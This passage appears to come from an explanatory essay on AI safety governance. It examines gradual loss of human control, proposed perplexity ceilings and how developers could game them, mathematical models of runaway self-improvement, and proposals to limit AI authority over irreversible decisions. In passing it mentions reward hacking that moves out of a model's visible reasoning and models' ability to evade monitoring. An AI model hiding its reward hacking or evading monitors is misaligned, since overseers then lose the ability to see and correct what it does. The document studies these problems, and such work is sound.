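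The ability to reverse a decline can disappear before V shows any loss. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how an organisation might hand over its decisions to AI systems. It first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. Each step saves time or money and removes only a little human control. The organisation also cuts staff and redesigns its other work around the systems, so going back becomes more expensive. Two organisations can perform equally well today even if only one still has people who could take over. The description of the state has to include that capacity to distinguish between them.

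The decline can also come from many systems at once. Critch thinks extinction is more likely to result from the combined side effects of AI systems that each do what their users want than from a failure to align a single system. He compares this to pollution. If a river can absorb 60 tonnes of waste a year and 100 factories each have a permit for one tonne, the factories can all obey their permits and still release more waste than the river can absorb. A safety filter on each AI system has the same weakness if it checks only that system's own effects.

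### A ceiling on capability

Another approach is to limit what could cause a catastrophe instead of scoring the condition of humanity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower values mean better prediction. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. Developers would agree on perplexity limits and would not go below each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

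According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. The permitted set is {loss ≥ θ}, where θ can fall as monitoring improves. Every permitted state is viable because a developer can stay in the set by not training a better model, but it is harder to determine whether permitted models are safe.

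Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He regards loss as an excellent research tool, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists several OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

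| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. No limit on loss alone can allow GPT-4.5 while forbidding o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path. Optimisation would then move capability to where loss can't measure it, as it moved the reward hacking out of the written reasoning.

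Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this gap for open-weight models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held under a limit, capability gains that normally take 12 months would take about 23, or between 16 and 34 across the confidence interval. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers directly to the leading private models, especially once a limit has made other methods more attractive.

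Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one piece of text in 1,000 contains a Z, and a developer makes the model give each of these a probability of e^(−100). The average loss rises by about 0.1, so a model that should score 0.76 scores 0.86 but keeps almost all its useful ability. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing development, and would accept it as part of a larger set of rules.

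Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the same loss can mean different things at different companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Kaplan also favours several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers but harder to reduce to one number. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself lists the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of advances outside pretraining among the problems.

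### Models of runaway self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is one reason for wanting a ceiling. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when a capability score I(t) would reach infinity in finite time. If dI/dt ≥ aIᵖ with p > 1, it does so no later than

I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

With I(0) = 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 2, the limit is ten years. If growth follows the lower bound exactly, I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9. With p = 1, I(10) would be only 2.7.

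The mathematics is correct, but the runaway is built into the assumption that the inequality holds at every level of capability, however high. Data can cover only the levels that systems have reached. If the feedback weakened at I = 100, capability would not become infinite. The runaway also depends on the choice of scale. In the example with p = 2, the score 1 − 1/I contains the same information as I but rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

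Jafari and colleagues also give a theorem on preventing a runaway. It assumes a policy that keeps dI/dt ≤ a(I), where the integral of 1/a from the present level to infinity is infinite. I would then take infinitely long to reach infinity, by the same argument that kept w at zero under a Lipschitz condition. The theorem does not show how to find such a policy, which is the hard part. In their model, limits on electrical power help only if the productivity of each unit of computing does not rise too fast with I. If productivity is proportional to I², capability could still reach infinity in finite time on a fixed power supply.

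Keeping I finite is also a weak form of safety. The theorem allows a(I) = I, which lets capability grow a thousandfold in about seven years if time is measured in years. To keep I below a ceiling M, we could require dI/dt ≤ α(M − I) for some α > 0, which is the usual barrier inequality for B = M − I. The paper's abstract and conclusion mention barrier certificates, but its section on control omits them "for brevity". The theorem's further claim that I stays bounded if a has a finite upper bound is false, since a = 1 allows I to rise by 1 every year forever.

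The proposed test on real data estimates p and treats a failure to show that p > 1, together with a measured ceiling on growth, as a certificate of safety. If the estimate is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3, the test cannot reject p ≤ 1 at the usual 5% level, although the best estimate implies a runaway. Less data makes the standard error larger and this half of the certificate easier to obtain. A safety test should instead require strong evidence that p is at most 1, as another of the paper's criteria does.

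The estimate of p also depends on where the capability scale has its zero, which the paper treats as a convention. If dI/dt = I, then p = 1. Adding one point to every score gives J = I + 1, which grows at the rate J − 1. At J = 2, a 1% rise in J raises this rate by 2%, so the measured p is 2 and exponential growth looks like the start of a runaway.

### Limiting irreversible authority

Shu and Wei would restrict what AI systems have permission to do, which avoids scoring the state of the world. They set three boundaries:

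- AI systems have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
- They do not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, large computing clusters or capital accounts.
- Their authority to expand their own permissions and abilities grows at a rate of at most ε unless outsiders approve more.

An auditor can check permissions more easily than the health of a civilisation, and a mistaken decision does less harm if people can undo it. Shu and Wei argue that safety therefore does not require a proof that an AI system is always right. A decision-maker's "control mass" is the product of the rate of its decisions, their average impact, their reach and the fraction that take effect without outside reversal. Shu and Wei's main theorem is that if the three boundaries hold, the decision-maker with the most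 control mass is always a human institution.

This follows for irreversible decisions, because the first boundary sets the AI system's fraction to zero, but it doesn't follow for all decisions together. Suppose an AI system makes a million small, reversible decisions a day, each with impact 1 and reach 1, and half of them take effect without outside reversal. Its control mass is 500,000. A human institution that makes ten decisions a day, each with impact 10,000 and reach 1, has a control mass of at most 100,000. The informal proof covers only the areas where the boundaries already reserve authority for humans. The third boundary also doesn't provide the fixed upper limit that the theorem needs, because it limits only the speed of expansion. At a rate of ε per day, unapproved authority can grow by 1,000ε in 1,000 days.

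Human institutions can also cause catastrophes, so keeping humans in charge does not guarantee that the world stays in the safe set S. Shu and Wei warn that people who approve machine proposals under time pressure and with little information may have control in name only. When there is no time to wait, withholding authority from an AI system can cause an accident, as can a guardrail that can only refuse.

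The proposal also depends on a list of irreversible decisions. Some are obvious, but a series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result, as in Shu and Wei's own account of organisations that gradually lose the ability to do without AI. Deciding whether the next step belongs on the list requires a view of what counts as recovery and a model of the dynamics to predict whether people could still recover after that step.
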